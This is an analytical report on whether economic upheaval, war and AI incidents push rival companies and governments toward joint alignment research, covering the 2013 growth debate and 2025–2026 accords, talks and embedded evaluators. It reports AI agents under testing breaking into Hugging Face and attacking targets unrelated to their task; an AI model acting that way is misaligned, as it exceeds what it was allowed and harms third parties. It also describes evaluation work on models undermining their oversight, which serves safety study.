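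People disagree about whether alignment can have a test like this. Optimists can point to exercises like the imagined laboratory's search for planted goals, where succeeding 19 times out of 20 would also be a 95 percent success rate. Sceptics can answer that a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, and that a more capable model might behave well only when it knows it is being tested. If the sceptics are right, a laboratory could report excellent results every year without making anyone safer, and its members would struggle to know whether to keep funding it.

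### When danger speeds up the wrong research

Bush would support a project only if it could help win the war. The atomic bomb took priority over advanced rockets because it was more likely to be ready in time, and military leaders wanted it quickly because Germany was probably working on one too. OSRD's medical branch had about a tenth of the budget of the branch that developed weapons and other military equipment.

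A government that feared a rival's AI might divide its money in much the same way. That could increase cooperation and safety research, but also the danger. Suppose that at the current pace, researchers would learn how to make AI safe in four years and developers would build a dangerous system in five. If an emergency programme doubled the speed of safety research but tripled the speed of AI development, the safety work would take two years, but the dangerous system would arrive in 20 months.

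Some wartime spending would probably go to alignment, because generals want weapons that obey orders. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) sent scientists to the front, partly to stop soldiers from using new devices for jobs the devices could not do. But armed forces, like companies, would have the most reason to fix faults they noticed in systems they already had.

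The response also depends on the source of the danger. Reactor accidents and COVID-19 offered no way to gain an advantage over a rival, so INPO and Warp Speed put their effort into protection. An accident caused by an American company's own AI would therefore be more likely to lead to safety funding than would news that China had taken the lead.

### What a safety project could arrange in advance

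These projects had surprisingly little long-term funding, even though it would be an obvious protection against a change of government. OSRD wrote contracts for periods such as six months and extended them if the work went well. The Soviet Union promised vaccine one year at a time, and the German fund began with a single grant.

Other arrangements kept projects funded. A Soviet official told Henderson that once the economic plan included a production quota for vaccine, factories were likely to meet it every year. INPO's members pay by a fixed rule, so they don't have to renegotiate each company's share. Warp Speed committed its $13 billion within eight months, which left later politicians much less to cancel. A safety project that collected all its money at the start would have to protect it from inflation.

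AI companies could copy INPO's rule by paying in proportion to their computing power. If they paid 1 percent of their recent spending on computing and infrastructure, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would contribute about $900 million a year, around 90 times the size of the original AI Safety Fund. The payments would rise as the companies grew and the danger increased, but they would fall if the companies' spending collapsed, so the project would need reserves.

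Governments could prepare much of what OSRD had to invent in a hurry. They could settle who would own any discoveries, write standard contracts and get permission for competitors to share safety research. They could also keep a list of capable researchers, and the Alignment Project's applications from 466 institutions would be a good start. Gross and Sampat suggest a special research agency that a government could activate in a crisis. These preparations cost little and would be useful even without a crisis.

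A joint project also needs a plan for losing borrowed staff. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) reports that when the US health department took sole charge of the Warp Speed work in 2022, it had not dealt with the loss of specialists from the defence department. INPO borrows about 60 of its roughly 400 staff from its members, so it would lose only part of its expertise if they left. The imagined laboratory, which borrows 400 researchers from four companies, would be much more vulnerable to such a loss.

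A project that included rival governments would benefit from a host that none of them controlled, as the WHO was for smallpox eradication, and from a private way to settle technical disputes. It would also be less likely to break up if leaving cost members money. Insurers could charge more to AI companies that left, and governments could refuse to buy from them. Neither measure would do much to stop a government from leaving, and both would require laws or contracts, which are easier to agree on before a crisis than during one.

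The German fund is a reason to protect a project's purpose as well as its budget. The founding agreement could bar the laboratory from developing weapons or more capable AI, and require every government's consent to change this rule. Members could also keep part of the money where no single government could seize it. A new government could still recruit the researchers for a military programme, but it would have to do so openly and without the other members' money.

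## Would upheaval slow AI development as well?

Upheaval could make joint safety research harder and still leave people safer if it delayed dangerous AI more than it delayed the research. The best-known debate about this began with Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), which asked whether a poorer world would be more likely to survive advanced AI. FAI, or Friendly AI, is AI whose goals remain good for people even as it improves itself.

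Yudkowsky compared an economy that grows by 4 percent a year, and so doubles in about 18 years, with one that grows by 1 percent and doubles in about 70. He leaned towards thinking the slower one had better odds. He would rather live in a world where dangerous AI was due in 2055 than in one where it was due in 2035, but he did not recommend slowing the economy on purpose.

This debate is useful because its participants worked out how a weaker economy might affect AI development and safety research differently. It is only indirectly about upheaval, though, since a country can grow slowly for decades without a riot or a bank failure.

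### Research that many people can share

Yudkowsky expected safety research to consist mostly of mathematical insights that build on one another, so researchers would have to finish one before starting on the next. He thought developers of unfriendly AI could assemble a system from many separately built pieces and would benefit more from additional computing power.

Suppose safety requires four discoveries, made one after another, and each takes three years. The research then takes 12 years no matter how many people join. Suppose also that AI development takes 1,200 person-years of work that can be divided freely among developers, so 100 developers would also need 12 years. If a boom doubles both workforces, dangerous AI arrives after six years, when the safety researchers are halfway done. If a depression halves both, dangerous AI takes 24 years and the safety researchers still finish in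 12.

The researcher Katja Grace replied that growth should have the opposite effect on shared work. If the population stays the same and the economy becomes more productive, each researcher gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then complete work that would otherwise have passed between several people, which helps research that is hard to divide among people. Christiano, who also took part in the debate, agreed with Grace and thought Yudkowsky had this effect backwards.

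Grace's point matters even more for upheaval than for slow growth. A chain of discoveries needs people who remember the earlier ones, and upheaval breaks up teams, as the Soviet collapse did in Russia. If the people who made the second discovery leave, their successors may need years to catch up, in which case the depression in the example would lengthen the 12 years.

Wei Dai, another participant, initially agreed with Yudkowsky. In his example, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and each year the world does 10 units of work on unfriendly AI and one on friendly AI. Unfriendly AI is 100 years away without growth, and about 35 years away if both efforts grow by 5 percent a year. In both cases, the world will have done only 100 of the 2,000 units of work on friendly AI by then. The slower world is better off only because it has 65 more years in which something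 could change the ratio between the two efforts.

Yudkowsky hoped the number of people worried about such risks would grow faster than the economy and so change the ratio. Upheaval might add years too, but it could bankrupt those people's donors.

Hard times may also reduce safety research more than AI development. In a comment on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later co-wrote the paper on disempowerment spirals, suggested that this difference matters more than how easily people can share the work. AI development often pays off quickly, while safety research is a luxury in the short term, so Cotton-Barratt leaned towards thinking that richer societies would put a larger share of their effort into safety. For example, if a depression cut incomes and AI spending by 10 percent but safety spending by 20 percent, safety would fall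 further behind.

### Christiano's objection

Christiano's main complaint was that Yudkowsky's argument depended on too many doubtful claims:

1. Whether people build friendly or unfriendly AI matters more to the future than anything else.
2. They will build it fairly soon, and relevant work has already begun.
3. The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI can keep its goals stable.
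4. That theory is difficult mainly because each step depends on the last.
5. A small boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how many people share the work on AI.

Christiano gave each of these at most an even chance, and all five together less than 1 percent. Christiano also argued that growth speeds up most things people are trying to do more than it speeds up wars and accidents, so a fast-growing world goes through fewer wars before it reaches any given technology. For example, if the chance of a major war is 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one is 18 percent over 20 years and 33 percent over 40.

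Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by breaking it into enough steps. A list of everything that had to happen before the moon landing might include steps that turned out to be unnecessary and leave out other routes to the same result. He thought Christiano's second claim was irrelevant and the third and fourth amounted to a single claim. Multiplying Yudkowsky's own odds for the remaining claims gives a chance of roughly 50 to 66 percent.

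Yudkowsky's warning is fair. It also applies to multiplying the probabilities of the four premises about upheaval, because disorder could make AI more dangerous in ways those premises leave out. But Christiano's doubts about the third and fourth claims look stronger now than in 2013, because researchers have since found many ways to work on safety that do not start from a theory of stable goals.

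### Do richer societies buy more safety?

Some economists have argued that faster growth is safer in the long run. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a world in which new technology makes catastrophe more likely, but people can reduce the danger by giving up some consumption. As they get richer, they miss that consumption less and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk of catastrophe first rises and then falls.

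Stopping partway is dangerous in this model because the risk never goes away. A 0.1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe adds up to about 63 percent over a thousand years. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, a sudden jump in technology that skips ten years of the risky period raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65 percent to 65.7 percent.

The result is much less clear if the danger comes from inventing new technologies rather than from having them. Suppose the world will run ten experiments, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 9.6 percent whether the experiments take ten years or one. If rushing makes each experiment riskier, going slower is safer. AI seems to fit this case at least partly, because much of the danger comes from building a system more capable than people for the first time.

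Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments choose sensible safety policies and that the technologies affecting the risk speed up together. They point out that speeding up only some of these technologies can have the opposite effect. In a newer version (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and could easily be high.

The assumption about policy is the biggest problem with applying the model to upheaval. In a discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), one reader quoted the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that the model treats the world as if it made one collective decision about safety. Such a world would never have built nuclear arsenals. Real countries pay for dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and getting richer does not remove that fear. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025)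 likewise notes that a lack of coordination could stop a richer society from buying more safety.

These models therefore assume the cooperation that upheaval might destroy. Another reader of the 2019 draft pointed out that if advanced AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-run fall in risk that growth would bring may never happen.

### Hard times and patience

Several people in the 2013 debate expected a weak economy to make people behave worse. One, who has since deleted the account, argued that a slowdown would make people more eager to take technological risks that might restore growth, and less willing to fund or listen to cautious dissenters. Yudkowsky replied that one could argue the opposite just as easily, since people in a boom may want to rush ahead with everything. Years later, Eli Tyre added that AI would probably be safer if people developed it in a society with plenty of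 trust and little scarcity, and that slow growth might make society more bitter and cutthroat.

The economist Benjamin Friedman (2005) draws on a good deal of history to argue that rising living standards usually make a society more tolerant and more committed to democracy, and that stagnation often does the opposite. For example, the typical American family's income rose little between the early 1970s and the early 1990s. Hostility to immigrants grew and anti-government militias flourished, and both eased after incomes began to rise again.

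Friedman accepts that such changes have many causes and that countries such as China and Singapore have grown rich without becoming democratic. A critic who reviewed Friedman's book, *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, for the *Journal of Markets & Morality* in 2006 found some of the evidence unconvincing. Tolerance within a country is also different from cooperation between governments, although voters who resent foreigners may not want to pay for a laboratory shared with them.

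Friedman counts only growth that raises living standards for a clear majority of citizens. AI could make the economy grow quickly while most people's incomes stagnated or fell. If Friedman is right, such a country could become less tolerant and less cooperative while its AI companies had more money than ever. Cooperation on safety research would then suffer as it would under slow growth, but researchers wouldn't get the extra years that slower AI development would give them.

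### How safety research has changed

Yudkowsky pictured a few people working out a mathematical theory. Much of today's safety research consists of experiments on large models. Different teams can run many experiments at once, as the Alignment Project's 60 groups do. Extra years matter less for this work, because more people and chips can replace some of that time.

Extra years also help less if they come early. With three more years to study today's models, researchers might learn a lot about them and still miss faults that appear only in more capable ones.

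Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that adding researchers or computing power helps only if a project can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Teams of AI research agents make this easier. They could help safety researchers as much as developers, but the developers own the best agents and may not share them.

Some research still fits the 2013 picture. In work on debate between AI systems, for example, theorists and experimenters have to wait for each other's results. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for work like this, provided the researchers stay together and keep getting paid during the upheaval.

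### Comparing two speeds

Suppose safety research needs six more years and dangerous AI is five years away, so that safety loses by a year. The effect of upheaval depends on how much it slows each of them:

| Speed of AI progress | Speed of safety research | Dangerous AI arrives after | Safety research finishes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5 years | 6 years |
| 60% | 80% | 8.3 years | 7.5 years |
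| 60% | 60% | 8.3 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 60% | 5.6 years | 10 years |

Safety research comes first only in the second row. Slowing both by the same proportion doesn't change the order. With these starting figures, safety research comes first only if it keeps more than 1.2 times (6 ÷ 5) as large a share of its normal speed as AI progress does. If AI progress falls to 60 percent of its normal speed, safety research has to stay above 72 percent.

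The upheaval also has to last long enough for safety research to finish first. If AI progress falls to 60 percent of its normal speed and safety research to 80 percent for only two years, and both then recover, dangerous AI arrives after 5.8 years and the safety research finishes after 6.4. At those rates, the upheaval would have to continue for more than five years for the safety research to finish before dangerous AI arrives. Past financial crises had their strongest political effects within five years, so a typical crisis might end too soon to help much.

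### A financial crash

A crash is probably the most favourable kind of upheaval for safety, because AI development now depends on enormous spending. Companies that rely on new investment would have to cancel data centres. Others could continue for some time. Anthropic, for example, had enough money when it filed to sell shares to pay for more than three years of computing and infrastructure at its recent rate of spending. A crash also would not destroy chips already installed.

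Safety research costs much less than AI development, but it has few main funders, and they could fail together because many depend on the AI industry. If a crash cut AI progress to 60 percent of its current speed and safety research to 50 percent, the safety research would take 12 years, while dangerous AI would arrive in 8.3 years.

On the other hand, a safety project with reserves might do better than before. The price of renting computing power would probably fall, and companies would lay off skilled researchers whom the project could hire. If the project kept safety research at 80 percent of its earlier speed, safety research would gain ground relative to AI development. Today's joint safety programmes are so small that governments could prevent much of the damage for very little money by their standards.

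### Domestic unrest

Riots and strikes would probably slow AI development much less than joint safety research. Companies can run data centres in several places, and their researchers do not need a stable government to train a model next month. A joint laboratory needs governments to approve budgets and keep their promises, so its work is more vulnerable to upheaval. The last row of the table, with AI at 90 percent and safety research at 60 percent, is a plausible guess for such a laboratory.

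Safety teams inside AI companies would be harder to disrupt, because they use the same buildings, chips and security as the rest of the company. If these teams did most of the important safety work, safety research might slow no more than AI development did, and the unrest would make little difference to which finished first.

Upheaval could slow AI development directly if people directed their anger at AI. A government that feared losing an election might stop companies from building data centres. This is plausible, since Amodei has described public hostility to the centres. But a ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. A desperate government might instead support AI companies, in the hope that growth would pay for help to the unemployed.

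### War and the supply of chips

A war over Taiwan could slow AI more than any crash. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including the AI chips Nvidia designs, and makes most of them in Taiwan. It buys its most advanced chip-printing machines from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. In a war, developers would still have their existing chips but could add new ones only much more slowly than usual.

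In 2013, Yudkowsky was unsure whether a recession would be good news but much more confident that slower progress in computer hardware would be. He reasoned that developers with weaker machines would need better algorithms and would take longer to build something dangerous.

If half of AI progress comes from adding chips and half from better methods, a complete halt in chip supply would halve the speed of progress, and dangerous AI would take ten years. Safety research would take 7.5 years at 80 percent of its normal speed, but 15 years at 40 percent. Whether safety research finished first would depend on who controlled the remaining chips. In Gan's baseline, moving all of the safety team's chips to capabilities research would give it only a tenth more computing power, but a government at war might take them anyway.

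Rivalry without fighting is probably more likely, and it would be worse for safety. Kawoomba, a participant in the 2013 debate, pointed out that something like a cold war between the United States and China would slow their economies but greatly speed up research with military uses. Luke Somers, another participant, thought a company was more likely than a nation at war to be satisfied with a limited AI tool. If rivalry raised AI progress to 130 percent of its normal speed and cut safety research to 90 percent, dangerous AI would arrive after 3.8 years and the safety research would finish after 6.7 years.

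Kawoomba also believed that governments spent far more on research than even the largest companies, but companies now pay for most of the work on the most capable AI models. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That maximum is about 0.4 percent of what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing for 2026. The US government still treats AI as a military priority. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly because of their military uses. A serious threat of war could lead the government to spend much more on AI.

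Even if the war slowed AI development enough for safety researchers to finish first, developers on both sides would still have to learn about the researchers' method and adopt it, and wartime secrecy could prevent that.

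## Have AI incidents made rival companies and governments cooperate on safety?

Several alarms about AI since 2023 are a more direct test of how people will respond to dangerous AI than wars, diseases and nuclear accidents are. They have led rival companies and governments to talk more and accept some outside oversight. But they have produced very little money for joint alignment research, and no agreement yet binds anyone to develop AI more slowly.

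### The Bletchley summit and the safety institutes

In 2023 the release of GPT-4 and public warnings from AI researchers made many governments worry about catastrophic risks. That November, Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included the United States and China, but the declaration did not require them to spend money or restrain their developers.

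Britain and the United States founded government AI safety institutes at about the same time, mainly to test new models. A year later, nine countries and the European Union formed a network of such institutes, without China. At its first meeting, members and foundations announced a little over $11 million for research on AI-generated content such as fake images, not on alignment.

The alarm soon faded. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement of a summit in Paris, and Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and by the end of the year the network had also dropped "safety" from its name. The institutes went on testing models, so some of the cooperation continued in a narrower form.

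The British institute also launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, 20 months after the Bletchley summit. This is probably the clearest case of an alarm about AI leading to joint funding for alignment research. If an alarm in July 2026 led to funding after the same delay, the money would arrive in March 2028. By then, AI would probably have overtaken the best human researchers, if the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is right.

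### A break-in and a call to slow down

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described the agents as attacking targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack.

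The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Similar but less severe incidents had also occurred at Anthropic. Amodei therefore urged every leading company to act as if the break-in had happened to it, much as American nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island.

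Employees of rival companies also published a joint statement that July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. The statement does not commit any company to slowing down.

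Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* explained in their comments why they wanted governments involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no one is willing to stop alone. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, thought pacing would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the arrangements voluntarily, before the government joined in.

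Amodei's September essay went further and proposed three steps. Companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. Anthropic firmly committed only to the first step, the one it could take alone.

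Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to reveal much about how dangerous AI might behave. Current models are far more useful to study, so an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. On this argument, slowing down is worthwhile only if somebody does that research in the meantime, but the three steps include no joint budget for it.

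Soon after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about AI, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk agreed that development should slow down, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. President Trump pushed back, and the White House did not want to lose its lead over China. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI had put its plans on hold during its safety work.

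The two companies' leaders disagreed about how much they could do without the government. Amodei wanted the government's help because some forms of coordination would be legally difficult. ABC News reported that Altman thought OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. Altman's position gives companies less excuse to delay, although a company can work on its own safety without coordinating with anyone.

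### How strict could a speed limit be?

Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint rules for testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that build better versions of themselves would be harder still. According to the essay, as quoted by ABC News, a country would lose little of its strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast."

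A mild limit could be easier to sustain because members would gain less by cheating. In the repeated game between two members of a laboratory, a member who cheated alone received 5, and the threat of retaliation deterred cheating only if members valued next year's benefits at least half as much as this year's. If a mild limit reduced that payoff to 4, they would need to value next year's benefits at least a third as much.

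But a small advantage in speed might grow if AI can improve itself. Suppose the limit lets developers double their AI's research ability every six months, but one developer secretly doubles its own every three. After a year, that developer's AI has improved 16-fold and everyone else's fourfold. Inspectors would therefore have to find cheating quickly, which is why Amodei treats evaluators inside the companies as the key to verifying any agreement on pace.

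Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed a slowdown, and it would benefit from one that kept every company in its current position. This is a good reason for outsiders to help set the limit, though it doesn't show that the proposal was insincere, and companies that were behind also supported it.

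In November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining American legislation that would require companies to assess risks, accept tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and pace the most capable systems more generally. Amodei still considers a complete pause impossible and undesirable. Anthropic has taken what Amodei calls first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hopes to formalise them over time.

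Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of Amodei's outline, including letting states pass stricter laws and keeping companies liable for harm they cause carelessly. He is more sceptical of Anthropic's "race to the top", its plan to build leading models and push competitors to copy its safety practices. He argues that to lead, Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence, which encourages the others to race as well, and that this is a poor trade-off if the safety practices they copy are still inadequate.

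### Washington and Beijing

Later in September, Trump hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, in the United States. Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the American government announced regular talks on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) The channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Using it would require them to share some information during an emergency, but not to do research together.

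The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for AI to remain "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks. Either government could therefore later deny having made it.

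These talks are still evidence that rivals can cooperate on AI, since they began while the two countries were competing over chips and military power. The parts that Bessent and China described concern human control, which both governments want because neither gains from a weapon that doesn't follow orders. The two governments have much less reason to help each other build AI that follows orders more reliably.

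### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump invited technology executives to the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that refers vaguely to future laws and that Trump called "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, praised the companies for accepting responsibility for AI safety.

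The signatories promised four things, which Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, summarises:

- controls that track what models can do in sensitive fields such as biology, check their alignment and block cyberattacks
- a dedicated team to manage those controls
- an outside auditor to check that the controls work
- an independent committee of each company's board to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports

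Several of the companies already did some of this. The part closest to joint work is a plan to meet regularly and agree on safety standards and best practices, which would help companies adopt what researchers have already learned. Deutscher also quotes the signatories' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is nearly the opposite of a joint laboratory, whose members would share responsibility for solving the problem.

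The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form its safety team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for its controls by 31 December, and will have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The promises remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The wording on boards is weaker still. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

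Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about another danger. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both told the US government before publishing the statement, and both withheld their methods. These fierce competitors handled the danger together, but doing so required little sacrifice, because neither had to give the other its chips, staff or a lead in the market.

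### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the most concrete result of the alarm so far. They work inside an AI company, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks, and can examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. In Amodei's proposal, they would have desks, access badges and company laptops.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help criminals. Evaluators, who should not own shares in the company they evaluate, can see that information and tell the public what they conclude from it. Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access in October. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

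METR's first report from inside Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of this arrangement. The report's estimate of the company's progress led to shorter timelines in several forecasts, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

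Guest and colleagues warned about this problem of "dual-use" findings in 2023. Competitors would probably learn something about safety from the missing evidence, but they might also learn how to advance faster. A joint laboratory that included those competitors would face the same conflict with every discovery. Rivalry can therefore limit shared research even among companies that all believe the danger is serious.

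Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilot programmes with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Researchers told NPR that the access fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's staff, the staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

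OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and pointed out that nobody had forced the company to do anything. But OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. If companies start measuring themselves against the accord, they could find it easier to retreat from stronger promises they made individually.

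The pilots do include some alignment research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six of its staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. They will look for this behaviour during training, in tests and while OpenAI uses the models internally, and examine whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning. Apollo may also publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks of work on whether OpenAI's tests catch behaviours such as deception and manipulation.

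Apollo's programme amounts to two person-years of work (six people for four months). The imagined laboratory, with 400 borrowed researchers for five years, would provide 2,000 person-years. The pilots could still be very useful, because the staff can study models that outsiders never see. But they check one company's work, and the other companies contribute nothing.

### What the promises commit anyone to

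Most of the responses in 2026 provided oversight or opportunities to talk:

| Response | Who made it | What it provides | What holds them to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | 1,386 employees | A request for tools to slow development | Nothing |
| US–China dialogue, September | Two governments | Talks and a channel for incidents | Each government's interest in continuing |
| White House Accord, September | Six companies | Internal controls, outside auditors and meetings on standards | Reputation and the possibility of new laws |
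| Anthropic's evaluators, from October | Anthropic | Outside oversight and some shared findings | A public promise and agreed terms |
| OpenAI's evaluators, November | OpenAI | Outside oversight and some shared findings | Signed agreements for limited pilots |
| Trump–Xi talks, November | Two presidents | A reported understanding about human control | No published text |

None of these responses funds a joint alignment programme or pools computing power for one. The tools the employees asked for would probably require some research, but mainly into how to measure and limit AI development.

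The agreements with evaluators probably bind the parties most firmly, since they settle matters such as confidentiality and what an evaluator may publish, but a company can decline to renew a pilot that produces embarrassing results. California's law on the most capable models requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The state passed it in 2025, before the July break-in, so it was not a response to that incident.

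No agreement slows anyone down either. Anthropic has told investors that it won't slow its most advanced work unless the rest of the industry does. On the day of the accord, according to Basu, OpenAI announced products designed to make its AI more independent. The companies agreed fairly quickly to let outsiders monitor AI development, but nobody has solved the problem of getting them to agree to slow it. This is a weakest-link problem, because a single company that refuses can undermine the whole agreement.

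### Elections, lawsuits and export controls

Alarm about AI has also created new conflicts. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. Brockman gave the money personally, but senior people at two potential partners were still funding opposing campaigns. Brockman later signed the White House Accord for OpenAI alongside Amodei, so the election fight did not prevent a voluntary agreement.

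Some politicians treat AI safety as a partisan cause. In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would favour it, and Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman for Trump's supporters. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of hype and "doomerism". An official who accepted those accusations might see a joint laboratory as a subsidy for a political opponent.

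On the day OpenAI announced its evaluators, California sued it over the July attack, which the state called a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Lawsuits like this can give companies a good reason to invest in safety, since they may have to pay damages. But lawsuits can also lead company lawyers to discourage frank reports about mistakes, because someone could use the reports in court. Other companies may then repeat those mistakes.

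Export controls affect joint research more directly. Amodei wants to negotiate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips, and Mowshowitz supports three bills that would tighten such restrictions. In October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public, so researchers could still share published alignment work abroad, but unpublished models and methods would be harder to share.

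In June 2026 the US government also used export controls to force an American company, Anthropic, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, as Lawfare describes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A similar order could take away the models that a joint laboratory was studying. The June order and the election spending both came before the break-in at Hugging Face, so neither was a reaction to it, but they show that companies and governments were already divided when it happened.

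### Does partisan attention help?

People who want more safety research disagree about whether political conflict helps their cause. Some fear that once one party adopts AI safety, the other will automatically oppose it. A project that needs money every year would then depend on its supporters winning every election. US climate policy is a discouraging example. Congress passed its largest climate law in 2022 with no Republican votes, and three years later a Republican Congress cut short many of the law's tax credits.

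Others think being ignored is worse. Legislators rarely spend money on a problem that no voter mentions, and an election campaign can force candidates to take a position. The climate law also paid for three years of projects that might otherwise have received nothing. Some campaigners now want much more public pressure. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report the launch of Team Human, a movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

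AI safety does not yet divide American politicians along party lines as neatly as climate change does. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. The vote shows that the parties could act together on AI when an issue mattered to both, but not that they agreed about catastrophic risks. Senators had many different reasons for their votes, including protecting children and defending the powers of their states.

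The better strategy may depend on how long the research takes. Suppose one party alone has a 60 percent chance of getting the laboratory funded, and that funding has only a 50 percent chance of surviving each later election. A cross-party deal has a 25 percent chance of success, but its funding has a 90 percent chance of surviving each election. The partisan route is then more likely to keep the laboratory funded through one election (30 percent to 22.5 percent), but the cross-party route is more likely to keep it funded through two (about 20 percent to 15 percent). A five-year laboratory would face at least two congressional elections.

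### Did the alarm cause the cooperation?

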